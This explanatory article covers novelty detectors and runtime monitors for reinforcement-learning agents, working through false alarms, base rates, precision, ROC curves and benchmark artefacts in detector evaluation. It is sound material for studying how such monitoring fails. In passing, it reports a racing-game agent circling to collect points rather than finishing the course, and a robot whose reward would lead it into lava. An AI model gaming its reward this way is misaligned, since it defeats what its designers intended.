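# False alarms, random states and threshold setting in novelty detectors for agents

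## What a novelty alarm is for, and what counts as a false one

A novelty detector is a program that scores how much an agent's current situation differs from those it was trained on. An agent is a robot or a piece of software that chooses one action after another. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error. A reward function turns each situation into a number, and training shifts the agent towards actions that collect a higher total. People write that function, or train it from examples, with certain situations in mind. In other situations, the reward may have little to do with what they wanted, but the agent will keep pursuing it. An alarm when the situation becomes unfamiliar lets the agent stop, ask somebody or slow down before acting further.

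Much of the trouble with novelty detectors comes from false alarms. Counting them takes care, because whether an alarm is false depends on what it was meant to signal.

### The designed reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target across lawns and dirt paths. Alice rewards it for arriving quickly and for keeping off the grass. She doesn't anticipate lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it, and a robot that maximises that reward may drive straight into it. In the paper's grid-world version, Lavaland, the training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map is 5% lava and the rest is dirt and grass.

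Their proposal is to treat the designed reward as an observation about what Alice wants, made while she was thinking about the training map, and not as the full definition of it. Suppose the true reward is a list of weights w, one for each type of terrain, so that a path earns w·φ, where φ counts the cells of each type along the path. Let φ̃ be the average counts for an agent that follows the designed reward w̃ on the training map. The model of the designer is then

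P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

with a larger β for a more competent designer. In words, Alice probably picked a reward that produces good behaviour on the map she had in front of her. That map has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero and the lava weight drops out of the product. Alice would have been just as likely to write the same reward whether she dreaded lava or adored it. Working backwards from w̃ to w by Bayes' rule therefore narrows the weights on dirt and grass and leaves the lava weight as uncertain as it was before.

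The agent draws a sample of reward functions from what remains and takes the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. It avoided lava in the simple version, where the map labels each terrain, and in a harder version where each cell gave only 50 raw numbers and nothing marked lava as a category. It did worse when the designed reward used the output of a terrain classifier. The agent then had to learn from behaviour planned on the classifier's terrain categories, which meant finding a reward on the raw numbers that matched this behaviour and estimating how uncertain that reward was.

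Inverse reward design takes a lot of computation because it has to solve planning problems during inference, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a bottleneck. It also works only if the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward. A novelty detector is a cruder substitute that needs less computation. It compares the current situation with a record of training and infers nothing about rewards. The reasoning is that nobody had a chance to find out whether the reward was any good in situations that training didn't cover.

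### From a state to an alarm

If a robot delivers parcels along pavements for an eight-hour shift and scores its state ten times a second, it produces 10 × 3,600 × 8 = 288,000 scores per shift. The state is what the robot's sensors and internal records give at one moment: position, speed, wheel slip and a summary of the camera image. A transition is a state, the action the robot took there, and the state that followed. An episode is one run from start to finish, which here is a shift.

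*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for detectors of this kind, describes the usual arrangement. Engineers fit the detector on normal runs. It then gives each step of a new run a score, z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, and a larger score means stronger evidence that something is wrong. One of the simplest scores is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single reading is how many standard deviations it lies from the training average. If the robot's speed in training averaged 1.2 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.2, a speed of 1.8 is three standard deviations away. The score is the square of that distance, 9. With several readings, the formula also accounts for how they vary together.

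A detector that scores each state separately can miss a change in how one state leads to the next. On black ice, the robot's position and speed may each look ordinary even though the wheels no longer respond normally to motor commands. For such cases, Mittag and colleagues include a detector that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, then measures the error. It draws many predictions from several models and keeps the smallest error, so one accurate prediction is enough to keep the score low.

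The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. How to respond to an alarm is a separate design decision. Mittag and colleagues list deferring, intervening and reverting to a safe controller as possible responses. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that parks itself at the roadside. The delivery robot might halt, call a remote operator (deferral), or carry on at walking pace while keeping farther from obstacles. Each response has its own drawbacks, which affect where the threshold should be set.

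### Detection rate, false-positive rate and the ROC curve

To test a threshold, engineers need steps they already know to be normal or novel. Suppose they have 10,000 steps from normal shifts and 200 from staged novelties, and they try three thresholds. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Alarms on 200 novel steps | Detection rate | Alarms on 10,000 normal steps | False-positive rate |
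|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 95% | 1,000 | 10% |
| Medium | 160 | 80% | 100 | 1% |
| High | 100 | 50% | 10 | 0.1% |

The detection rate is the share of novel steps that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal steps that do. Raising the threshold lowers both. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the table gives three points on it. The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. AUROC describes the scores as a whole, so it can't be used to choose a threshold.

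Both rates depend on the unit counted, such as a step or an episode. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold of one of their detectors to target alarms in 1% of anomaly-free episodes. For the delivery robot, that would mean an alarm in about one normal shift in a hundred. A false-positive rate of 1% per step, as in the table's middle row, means about 2,880 alarms in every normal shift.

### What "novel" means

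The table applies only if someone can label each step as novel or normal. The usual technical term for novel is "out of distribution", but in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) found no consensus in earlier reinforcement learning research on what the term covers. They distinguish between an agent reaching a state it met too rarely in training and an agent acting in an environment where the same action in the same state now leads somewhere else. Their test examines transitions, and they designed it to also flag states whose outcomes are inherently random, however often the agent has visited them.

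Nasvytis and colleagues instead distinguish sensory anomalies from semantic ones. A sensory anomaly, such as a smudge on the lens, changes what the agent observes but not how the environment works. A semantic anomaly, such as altered gravity, changes how the environment works. They report that Haider and co-workers had reserved "out of distribution" for severe semantic changes, which left no good name for sensory anomalies. A car in a hailstorm has both at once, with ice on the camera and ice on the road.

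Even an agreed definition needs a cut-off. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in that sequence marks where the photographs leave the training distribution.

Here, a state or transition is novel when the conditions that produced it did not occur in training, whether the sensors, the dynamics or the place changed. An unusual outcome of conditions that did occur is not novel. If the robot trained in the rain, a rare skid on wet cobbles is a normal step with a high novelty score. States that are random by nature are also not novel, although a detector can keep scoring them as new indefinitely.

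### Three questions behind one alarm

The definition deliberately leaves out reward and danger. When an alarm goes off, it is easy to confuse whether the state is new, whether the designed reward is unreliable there, and whether acting there is dangerous. All three are true of lava, so Lavaland is a clear but slightly misleading example, because the three answers often differ.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, give an example of harmless novelty using CartPole, a simulated cart that must move left or right to keep a pole balanced. Their agent chose each push by simulating the physics one step ahead. They then changed the real physics but not the agent's simulation. Within reasonable limits, changing gravity or the strength of the push did not hurt the agent's performance, even though its predictions were now wrong. A steady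 sideways force on the cart did. To separate novelty from harm, they measure novelty by how dissimilar the new world is and harm by regret, and the agent can ignore the novelty when regret is zero. Regret is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action.

Rewards can also fail in familiar situations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a racing game in which the boat circles in place to collect points instead of finishing the course. The only harm is an unfinished race, and there is nothing new for a novelty detector to detect, because an agent with this habit has already circled many times.

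Familiar states can also be dangerous. Suppose the delivery robot is at a busy road crossing where it trained for months. The state is ordinary and the reward correctly includes a heavy penalty for collisions, but the robot can still be hit by a van if it misjudges a gap in traffic. It needs good brakes there, and a novelty alarm would not help.

Guérin and colleagues measured how far novelty diverges from error in image classifiers by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every new image and accepts every familiar one. They ran it on 27 sets of new images with two networks each. The most favourable sets showed kinds of objects the network had never learned, so every answer was bound to be wrong. Even on these sets, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median experiment, because the rest were mistakes on familiar images. With blurred, brightened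 or pixelated pictures, it missed more errors and also rejected a considerable share of correct answers. The percentages do not carry over to agents, because a mislabelled photograph is not the same as a misleading reward. But agents face the same underlying problem, since even a perfect novelty detector would not pick out exactly the cases that go wrong.

Some engineers respond by building a separate monitor for each concern. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, did so for a camera system that finds the runway during landing. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude fall within the approach that the system is meant to handle. Another compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges with those of the training images. A third checks whether the network's internal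 activity differs from its activity during correct detections. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay within the intended approach, and the team discarded the rest. A novelty detector fitted to the full set would have accepted many situations as normal that the system was never meant to face.

### False alarms and nuisance alarms

A novelty detector can raise two kinds of unwanted alarm. A false alarm occurs when nothing has departed from the training conditions. For example, a robot may be on its usual pavement in its usual weather when a chance combination of glare and wheel slip pushes the score over the threshold. A nuisance alarm occurs when something is new but calls for no change in what the agent does, as when the robot stops because someone has painted a mural on the post office wall.

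Aviation has a similar pair of terms with the boundary in a different place. The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), the United States aviation regulator's guidance on cockpit alerts, reserves "false alert" for a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A "nuisance alert" comes from a system that works as designed but is unnecessary in the circumstances. A novelty detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises false alarms all day with nothing broken, and by the aviation definition those would be nuisances. (Boult and colleagues use "nuisance novelty" for something else again, a novelty whose cost looks very different depending on whether one judges by the true state of the world or by what the agent can observe.)

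False alarms and nuisance alarms look the same to an operator, who sees a robot standing still for no good reason. But a false alarm raises the false-positive rate, while a nuisance alarm counts as a successful detection because the step was novel. Of the 160 detections in the middle row of the table, 120 might be nuisance alarms set off by murals, and neither the detection rate nor the ROC curve would show it.

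False alarms and nuisance alarms also need different remedies. Raising the threshold removes many false alarms, because random fluctuations in the score tend to be small. It works poorly against nuisance alarms, because a mural may score as high as a flooded underpass. If the threshold is high enough for the robot to pass the mural, the robot will also enter the underpass. Telling the two apart requires knowledge of the task, and the score measures only unfamiliarity.

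A nuisance alarm is also arguably not a mistake. Boult and colleagues point out that nobody can know the risk of an unknown thing until it becomes known, so regret is a score that people assign afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. That behavior was reasonable given the information the robot had, but they still list it as a limitation. They suggest having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions.

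## Why most alarms are false when the danger is rare

Suppose the delivery robot meets a dangerous novelty, such as a flooded underpass, on one step in 100,000 (the base rate), and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a shift of 288,000 steps, about three are dangerous. The detector flags nearly all of them, but it also flags about 2,880 normal steps, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is true.

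### The precision formula

The share of alarms that are true is the detector's precision. It follows from Bayes' theorem and three numbers: the base rate b, the detection rate D and the false-positive rate F. Of all steps, a fraction bD are dangerous and flagged, and a fraction (1 − b)F are normal and flagged. So

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

For the robot this is 0.0000095 / (0.0000095 + 0.0099999), or about one in 1,050.

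The formula is easier to handle as odds. Before any alarm, the odds of danger are 1 to 99,999. An alarm multiplies them by D/F, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 95 here, so they become 95 to 99,999. Almost all the room for improvement is in the false-positive rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the multiplier only to 100, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 950.

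For half the alarms to be true, bD must equal (1 − b)F, so the false-positive rate must be about 0.0000095, or roughly one in 100,000. As a rule of thumb, it has to be as small as the base rate. For nine alarms in ten to be true, it has to be about one in a million.

The alarm is still informative despite its low precision. A flagged step is 95 times as likely to be dangerous as an average step, and an unflagged step has only about a one in two million chance of being dangerous.

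The calculation so far leaves out nuisance alarms, which lower precision further. Suppose harmless novelties such as murals appear in one step in 1,000, and the detector flags them as readily as dangerous ones. Then only about one alarm in 100 would be for a danger, even if the detector never raised a false alarm.

### From steps to episodes and hours

The robot takes 36,000 steps an hour, so a false-positive rate of 1% per step means 360 flagged steps an hour, or one every ten seconds.

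*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) sets a detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on normal data, so the detector flags about 5% of normal observations. Episodes in the simulated moon landings of Mittag and colleagues last at most 500 steps. At a 5% rate, a normal episode of that length would produce 25 false alarms on average.

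If steps were independent and each had a false-positive rate of F, the chance of at least one alarm in n normal steps would be 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. With F at 5% and n at 500, fewer than one normal episode in 100 billion would pass without an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk per episode, as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. To keep that probability at 1%, F would have to be about one in 50,000 for the 500-step episode and one in 29 million for the robot's shift.

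Real scores aren't independent from step to step, because the camera sees almost the same scene a tenth of a second later. If low sun pushes the score over the threshold for three seconds, it produces 30 flagged steps, but anyone watching would see one alarm. This clustering doesn't change the average of 25 flagged steps per episode, but it makes an episode with no flagged steps much more likely. If the flagged steps come in bursts of ten and the bursts arrive at random, there are 2.5 bursts per episode on average, and about 8% of normal episodes have none.

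Statisticians who study extremes measure this bunching with the extremal index, Θ, which is one divided by the average number of threshold crossings in a burst. As Köhler, Heckens and Guhr (2026), in *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems*, explain, n crossings form about nΘ separate bursts. Engineers can estimate the index from the waiting times τ between crossings:

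Θ = 2(mean of τ)² / (mean of τ²).

The extremal index is 1 when crossings arrive at random and falls as they bunch together. The formula assumes that the process is stationary and that distant stretches of the record are nearly independent. A robot whose scores drift upwards all summer would violate the first assumption. If the robot's bursts average 30 steps, its 2,880 flagged steps form 96 bursts, or 12 an hour. Mittag and colleagues use a simpler rule, counting each unbroken run of flagged steps as one detection, so a score that flickers around the threshold would count several times.

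Counting bursts reduces the workload but may leave precision unchanged, because dangers also last many steps. If each danger lasts 30 steps, a rate of one dangerous step in 100,000 means one dangerous event in about ten shifts, during which the detector raises about 1,000 false bursts. Precision per event improves only if false bursts last longer than dangers, or if the detector catches a larger share of events than of steps.

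### Axelsson's argument

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the danger is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

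Axelsson, writing about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. That gives a base rate of two in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms are true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces the share of true alarms only to about 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. In the published test results Axelsson compared, every detector that flagged unusual behaviour, as a novelty detector does, had a false-positive rate at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed.

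Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that false-positive rates had improved at most tenfold since then, while the volume of data had grown by more. In his example, a network receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine 12 an hour, so each shift would need nearly 37,000 analysts. That figure depends on counting single packets, and Erbacher notes that the problem is milder for detectors that score whole sessions.

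Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some mean the share of normal cases that set off an alarm, and others mean the share of alarms that are false. For the delivery robot, the first is 1% and the second is 99.9%.

Axelsson's base rate was a guess, and he called his probabilities "subjective". Guessing is harder for novel dangers, which are by definition missing from the training record. A clean history is weak evidence that they are rare, because if 3% of shifts contained a dangerous novelty, a run of 100 shifts without one would still happen about one time in 20. But the conclusion holds even if the guess is far off. If danger were ten times as common as assumed, about 99% of the robot's alarms would still be false. For half of them to be true, the robot would have to be in danger for about five minutes of every shift, and its owners would probably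 have withdrawn a robot that was in danger that often.

Axelsson's choice of unit is more questionable. He treated each block of ten log records as one event and assumed that an intrusion fits inside one block. He acknowledged that an intruder posing as a legitimate user might leave a much longer trail of records, and that different detectors and intrusions call for different units. A detector that gathers evidence over a long trail has a better chance than his figures imply, though it takes longer to raise the alarm.

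He also assumed that a security officer would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false, which he inferred from studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. The precision formula doesn't depend on that assumption.

### A second, costlier check

The glare behind one false alarm is usually still there a tenth of a second later, and repeated alarms from the same glare add almost no evidence. If successive alarms were independent, waiting for more of them would be the simplest check. Each would multiply the odds of danger by 95, so three in a row would turn 1 to 99,999 into about 8.6 to 1. When alarms share a cause, a useful check needs evidence the detector didn't have, or a better way of judging the same evidence.

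Sinha and colleagues use a fast detector that compares a scene with scenes from normal runs. When it raises an alarm, a large language model assesses whether the anomaly is hazardous and picks a response. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. In written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, chose to intervene for 89% of hazardous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

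Every one of those scenarios contained an anomaly, so they measure how well the check removes nuisance alarms. If the check did equally well on the delivery robot's false alarms, the results over 100 shifts, with 288 dangerous steps, would be as follows.

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 274 | 288,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Check confirms 89% of true alarms and 10% of false ones | 244 | 28,800 | 1 in 119 |
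| Check confirms 89% of true alarms and 50% of false ones | 244 | 144,000 | 1 in 590 |
| Check confirms 89% of both | 244 | 256,000 | 1 in 1,050 |

The check in the second row raises precision almost ninefold, but more than 99% of the alarms it confirms are still false. It also dismisses some true alarms, which lowers the detection rate from 95% to about 85%. For half the confirmed alarms to be true, the check would have to confirm no more than about one false alarm in 1,200.

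In the bottom two rows, the check makes many of the same mistakes as the detector. Its performance matters on the steps the detector has already flagged, and the normal steps among these are the hardest to classify. A check that confirms 10% of ordinary normal steps may confirm far more of these. The check helps only if it confirms a larger share of true alarms than of false ones. If the shares are equal, it discards some true alarms and leaves precision unchanged.

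Shared inputs are one cause of shared mistakes. In a driving simulator, Sinha and colleagues found that their vision model sometimes described ordinary stop signs as "images of stop signs". If the detector and the language model both work from such a description, both may report an anomaly where there is none. Different programs can also err on the same cases without sharing a description. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports three detectors that all flagged "hard negatives", the difficult harmless cases, more often than ordinary harmless runs. A check on the robot's wheels or a radar reading would be less likely to repeat a camera's mistake. Engineers can test whether a check repeats the detector's mistakes by running it on a sample of the detector's false alarms.

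Each check also takes time. GPT-4 took an average of 19 seconds to reply in the drone tests. At that speed, 2,880 separate alarms in an eight-hour shift would take 15 hours to check, while 96 bursts would take half an hour. The robot also has to stay safe while it waits. The drone's planner kept several escape routes open during the delay, and in 500 simulated scenarios it always reached the landing place that the language model chose. A planner that looked for an escape only after it detected a danger succeeded in 15% of them.

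Designers can also combine detectors so that either one can raise the alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one such system, Sentinel, which pairs a fast detector with a slower vision-language model. Sentinel caught 88% of failures with 11% false alarms. This approach suits detectors that miss different failures, but each adds its false alarms to the total, so it can't replace a check that confirms alarms.

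### What a ROC curve leaves out

Doubling the number of normal steps in a test doesn't change the detection rate or the false-positive rate, apart from chance variation, because each is calculated from only one kind of step. The ROC curve plots these two rates, so it doesn't change either. Precision is calculated from alarms on both kinds of step, so it falls as normal steps become more common.

The invented test from the previous section, in which about one step in 50 was novel, shows the effect.

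| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision if one step in 100,000 is novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 10% | 16% | 1 in 10,500 |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 62% | 1 in 1,250 |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 91% | 1 in 200 |

The same ROC curve describes both situations. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that such curves can mislead readers when one class is much rarer than the other. Very low false-positive rates are also hard to see on the plot. If it is ten centimetres wide, a rate of one in 100,000 lies a thousandth of a millimetre from the left edge. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends examining the curve only up to the highest false-positive rate the application can tolerate.

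A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the detection rate) as the threshold moves. It reflects the base rate, but only that of the test data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% on a collection of AI agent runs in which 87% were failures. The paper calculates that a detector that caught 63% of failures at a 10% false-positive rate would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

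The precision formula can correct for a difference in base rate between testing and use. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, drew a precision-recall curve from a test with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, then used the formula to predict the curve for 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The prediction closely matched the measured curve. Engineers can do the same for a novelty detector by keeping its measured detection and false-positive rates and substituting the base rate they expect in use. If that rate is uncertain, they can draw a curve for each plausible value.

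Some researchers rank detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve because they think it suits rare events better than AUROC. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that it has no such general advantage. When two neighbouring scores are in the wrong order, correcting them raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they lie, but raises the precision-recall area more when the scores are high. This emphasis on high scores suits a robot that can stop only for the very highest ones, but it is poorly suited to cases where a missed danger is far worse than a needless stop, because the dangers most likely to be missed have low scores.

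## What benchmark scores for agent detectors show and hide

The precision formula requires a detection rate and a false-positive rate, and researchers usually measure both in a simulator. They let a trained agent run normally, then break something at a known step, so they can label every step and compare the detector's scores before and after the fault.

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early benchmark of this kind from seven standard control tasks. The faults they introduced included noisy or dead sensors, sideways wind and altered gravity. They avoided faults that made the agent crash at once, because a crash is easy to detect and an alarm is most useful before it happens. In their simulated moon landing, the average reward per episode fell from 213.5 to between 81 and 186, depending on the fault.

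### AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% detection

Suppose a detector gives three faulty steps scores of 9, 6 and 2, and three normal steps scores of 5, 3 and 1. The faulty step scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection describes a single point on the ROC curve. Researchers lower the threshold until the detector catches at least 95% of faulty steps, then measure the share of normal steps it flags. In the example, the detector has to catch all three faulty steps, so the threshold must be below 2, where it also flags two of the three normal steps. At 95% detection, a perfect detector flags no normal steps, and one that guesses at random flags about 95% of them.

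### Eight detectors on a moon lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, compares eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated landing craft. The craft's state is eight numbers: two each for position and velocity, the tilt, the rate of rotation, and whether each leg is touching the ground. At each step, the agent fires one of three engines or none. The team fitted the detectors on 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Each fault began at step 166 of 500 and lasted to the end, leaving the detectors 334 steps to raise an alarm.

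The highest average AUROC went to the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, which Haider and co-workers proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023). It is the detector described earlier that draws many predictions of the next state and keeps the smallest error:

z = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖²,

where s′ is the state the agent actually reached, ŝ is one of the predictions, and the minimum runs over all predictions from all the models. If the predicted speeds are 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0 and the actual speed is 1.4, the squared errors are 0.16, 0.01 and 0.36, so the score is 0.01.

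Ensemble disagreement also uses several predictive models, but its score is the spread of their predictions:

z = average of ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²,

where ŝₘ is the prediction of model m and s̄ is the average prediction. The state that the agent reached does not enter the formula, so if all the models make the same wrong prediction, the score is zero.

Two other detectors score the state itself. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each training state and sums the bumps to get a density p(x). The score, −log p(x), is high where few training states lie nearby. An autoencoder compresses a state x and rebuilds it as x̂, and the score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². The table summarises all eight detectors.

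| Detector | The score is high when | Mean AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Mean delay (steps, maximum 334) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | the next state is far from every prediction | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | recent averages, spreads or trends are unusual | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | few training states lie nearby | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | the models' predictions differ | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
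| Autoencoder | the rebuilt state is inaccurate | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | the state is far from the training average | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | the run moves away quickly from similar normal runs | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | small deviations add up over time | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM has the best AUROC and the longest delay. Delay is measured from the start of the fault to the next alarm, and a run with no alarm counts as 334 steps. PEDM's average of 272 steps therefore mixes late alarms with missing ones. A detector that raised an alarm immediately in 19% of runs and never in the rest would have about the same average.

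PEDM's long delay came from its threshold. Mittag and colleagues set it at the highest score in a held-back set of normal transitions, so one odd transition could determine it. For most of the other detectors, they used a high percentile of normal scores. PEDM's scores were usually higher during a fault than in a normal run, which is enough for a good AUROC, but they often stayed below the threshold until late in the run. For a fault that enlarged all the lander's movements, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 but took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps. Differences in the delay column therefore reflect the threshold rules as well as the detectors.

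### Scores that rise when nothing is wrong

A detector's scores can drift during a normal episode. For example, a model that predicts the lander's next state tends to make larger errors around touchdown. If researchers compare the steps before and after a fault begins in the same run, the faulty steps always come later, so a detector whose scores rise towards the end of every run will seem to have detected the fault.

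Mittag and colleagues measured this artefact by taking normal runs and labelling the last two-thirds of each as faulty. Since nothing had changed, a detector free of drift should have an AUROC of about 0.5. The Lyapunov detector reached 0.81, and five others, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

Matched-time comparison removes the artefact. The researchers run the same landing twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without, and compare step 300 of the faulty run with step 300 of the normal one. Both runs share the drift, so it cancels out. With this method, the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC over the nine faults fell from 0.90 to 0.54 and PEDM's from 0.94 to 0.87. When a fault changes the flight, the two landers soon end up in different places, so the scores also reflect the fault's consequences.

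In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew extended their earlier work to fifteen detectors and six simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and the video game Breakout, with ten separately trained agents for each task. They repeated the check on normal runs, and eight of the fifteen detectors reported a change in runs that had none. The choice of comparison also affected how useful it appeared to tell the detector which action the agent took. Doing so seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot with one agent and no matched runs, but the gain was 0.01 in the full study.

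Earlier results deserve some caution for this reason. Nasvytis and colleagues designed their detector, DEXTER, for faults that cause errors linked from one step to the next, as a smudged lens does. It summarises the last ten values of each reading with hundreds of statistics, then scores how easily random splits separate the result from normal data. On a stream of pure noise whose values became linked from one step to the next, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.89, while PEDM's was about 0.5. The order reversed for severe faults in CartPole, where PEDM scored 0.90 or more and DEXTER at most 0.71.

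*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two: the average of the last ten values, and a measure of how close the latest value is to the others. This cut computation about 600-fold, and DEEDEE's AUROC was higher than DEXTER's in 16 of 24 tests with linked noise. Both teams compared steps before and after the fault within one episode. DEXTER was not among the eight detectors that failed the November check on normal runs. That study did not include DEEDEE, whose moving average would follow any slow trend in the readings.

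### Calibration per time step

Matched-time comparison corrects the benchmark, but it doesn't help a detector on a robot in use, because there is no matching fault-free run to compare against. With a single threshold, the detector's false alarms cluster in the parts of an episode where normal scores are high, and it may miss faults in the parts where normal scores are low.

Calibration per time step addresses this directly. Engineers record many normal episodes and work out the average score μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at each step t. They then replace the raw score x(t) with

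z(t) = |x(t) − μ(t)| / σ(t).

Suppose normal scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 at step 20, and average 3 with a standard deviation of 1 at step 300. A raw score of 3 is then ten standard deviations above the average at step 20 but exactly average at step 300. Mittag and colleagues estimated such averages from 20 normal episodes per agent. For faults of medium severity, using them instead of one average for the whole episode raised AUROC by only 0.009 but made alarms come 16 steps earlier.

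The method suits tasks in which the step number helps predict what the agent is doing. Every moon landing starts with a descent, but a delivery robot might be anywhere at step 100,000 of its shift. Its engineers could instead calibrate by activity, with separate averages for kerbs, crossings and open pavement, provided the robot can reliably detect which one applies.

The study's own detector, ACTI, applies this calibration to a comparison of two models. The forward model gives the probability of the next state from the current state and action, and the other gives the probability of the current state from the next state and the same action. The raw score is the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, and ACTI averages the calibrated score over the last 20 steps. Its AUROC of 0.958 was the highest of the fifteen detectors, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. But the team recommends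 a simpler version with only the forward model, because its AUROC was statistically indistinguishable from ACTI's and it raised alarms two steps sooner. ACTI was also one of the eight detectors that falsely reported changes in normal runs, so calibration had not removed all of the drift.

### Fast alarms at a 5% false-positive rate

In the November study, Mittag and colleagues set nearly all the thresholds at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so the detectors flagged about 5% of normal steps. The detectors with the shortest average delays were ACTI (11.1 steps), a single-model prediction-error detector (11.8) and PEDM (12.5).

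Some of those alarms may be due to chance, because the first alarm after the fault begins counts as a detection whatever caused it. A detector that flagged 5% of steps independently at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average, even with no fault. Real false alarms come in bursts with long gaps between them, which makes the average wait longer. The Lyapunov detector also flagged 5% of normal steps, and its average delay was 225 steps. The evidence is better that ACTI's speed is mostly real. Without smoothing, it responded to faults of medium severity in 2.2 steps on average, much sooner than chance would explain. Averaging over 20 steps lengthened the delay to 6.2 steps and raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969.

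To catch 95% of faulty steps, ACTI had to flag 12.8% of normal ones, the lowest rate among the fifteen detectors. PEDM had to flag 22%. If the delivery robot's detector did as well as ACTI, it would flag about 37,000 normal steps per shift. If one step in 100,000 were dangerous, about one alarm in 13,500 would be true.

The 95% requirement is stricter than most robots need, since one prompt alarm is enough for a fault that lasts hundreds of steps. But the measure is also lenient, because researchers choose the threshold after seeing the scores of the faulty steps. In the July benchmark, they chose a new threshold for each run. Engineers have to pick one before the fault occurs and use it for every kind of fault.

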